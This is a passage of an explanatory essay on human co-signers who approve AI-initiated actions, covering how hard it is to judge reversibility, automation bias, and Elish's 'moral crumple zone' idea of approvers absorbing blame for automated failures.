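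Judging whether an action is reversible may require more expertise than it seems to. For example, a co-signer who doesn't know the bank's rules can't tell whether the company could recover a payment tomorrow. When unsure, the co-signer can treat the action as irreversible and ask someone who knows, though this causes more delays.

An action can pass all these checks and still be wrong. The chief executive may have authorised a purchase that has a sensible purpose and can be cancelled, but the AI may have badly overestimated what the goods are worth. A co-signer without the relevant knowledge probably won't notice. The employer could find an expert, since Ziadeh and Knoche found that automation bias was weaker among experts doing tasks from their own jobs. Otherwise, the employer should recognise that nobody has checked the AI's estimate.

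### Who takes the blame?

A co-signer who couldn't judge a decision may still take the blame if something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

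A signature could make this worse, because it is written evidence that someone agreed. An employer may therefore want a human signature even if it prevents very few errors. In Utah, Public Citizen objects that clinicians remain liable for their professional decisions while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent responsibility.

Elish's argument rests on case studies, so it doesn't show how often approvers take the blame. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how a faulty Post Office accounting system in Britain led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches. But they also write that people often blame the software after accidents involving autonomous vehicles.

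Co-signers who could be blamed for mistakes might be more careful, but they might also refuse anything unusual, or follow the AI because that seems easier to defend. An employer could make the blame fairer by having the signature state what the co-signer checked. The finance officer might sign, "I confirmed the account with the supplier and the approval with the chief executive." The officer would then be responsible for those two checks, and the people who chose and set up the AI would remain responsible for the rest.
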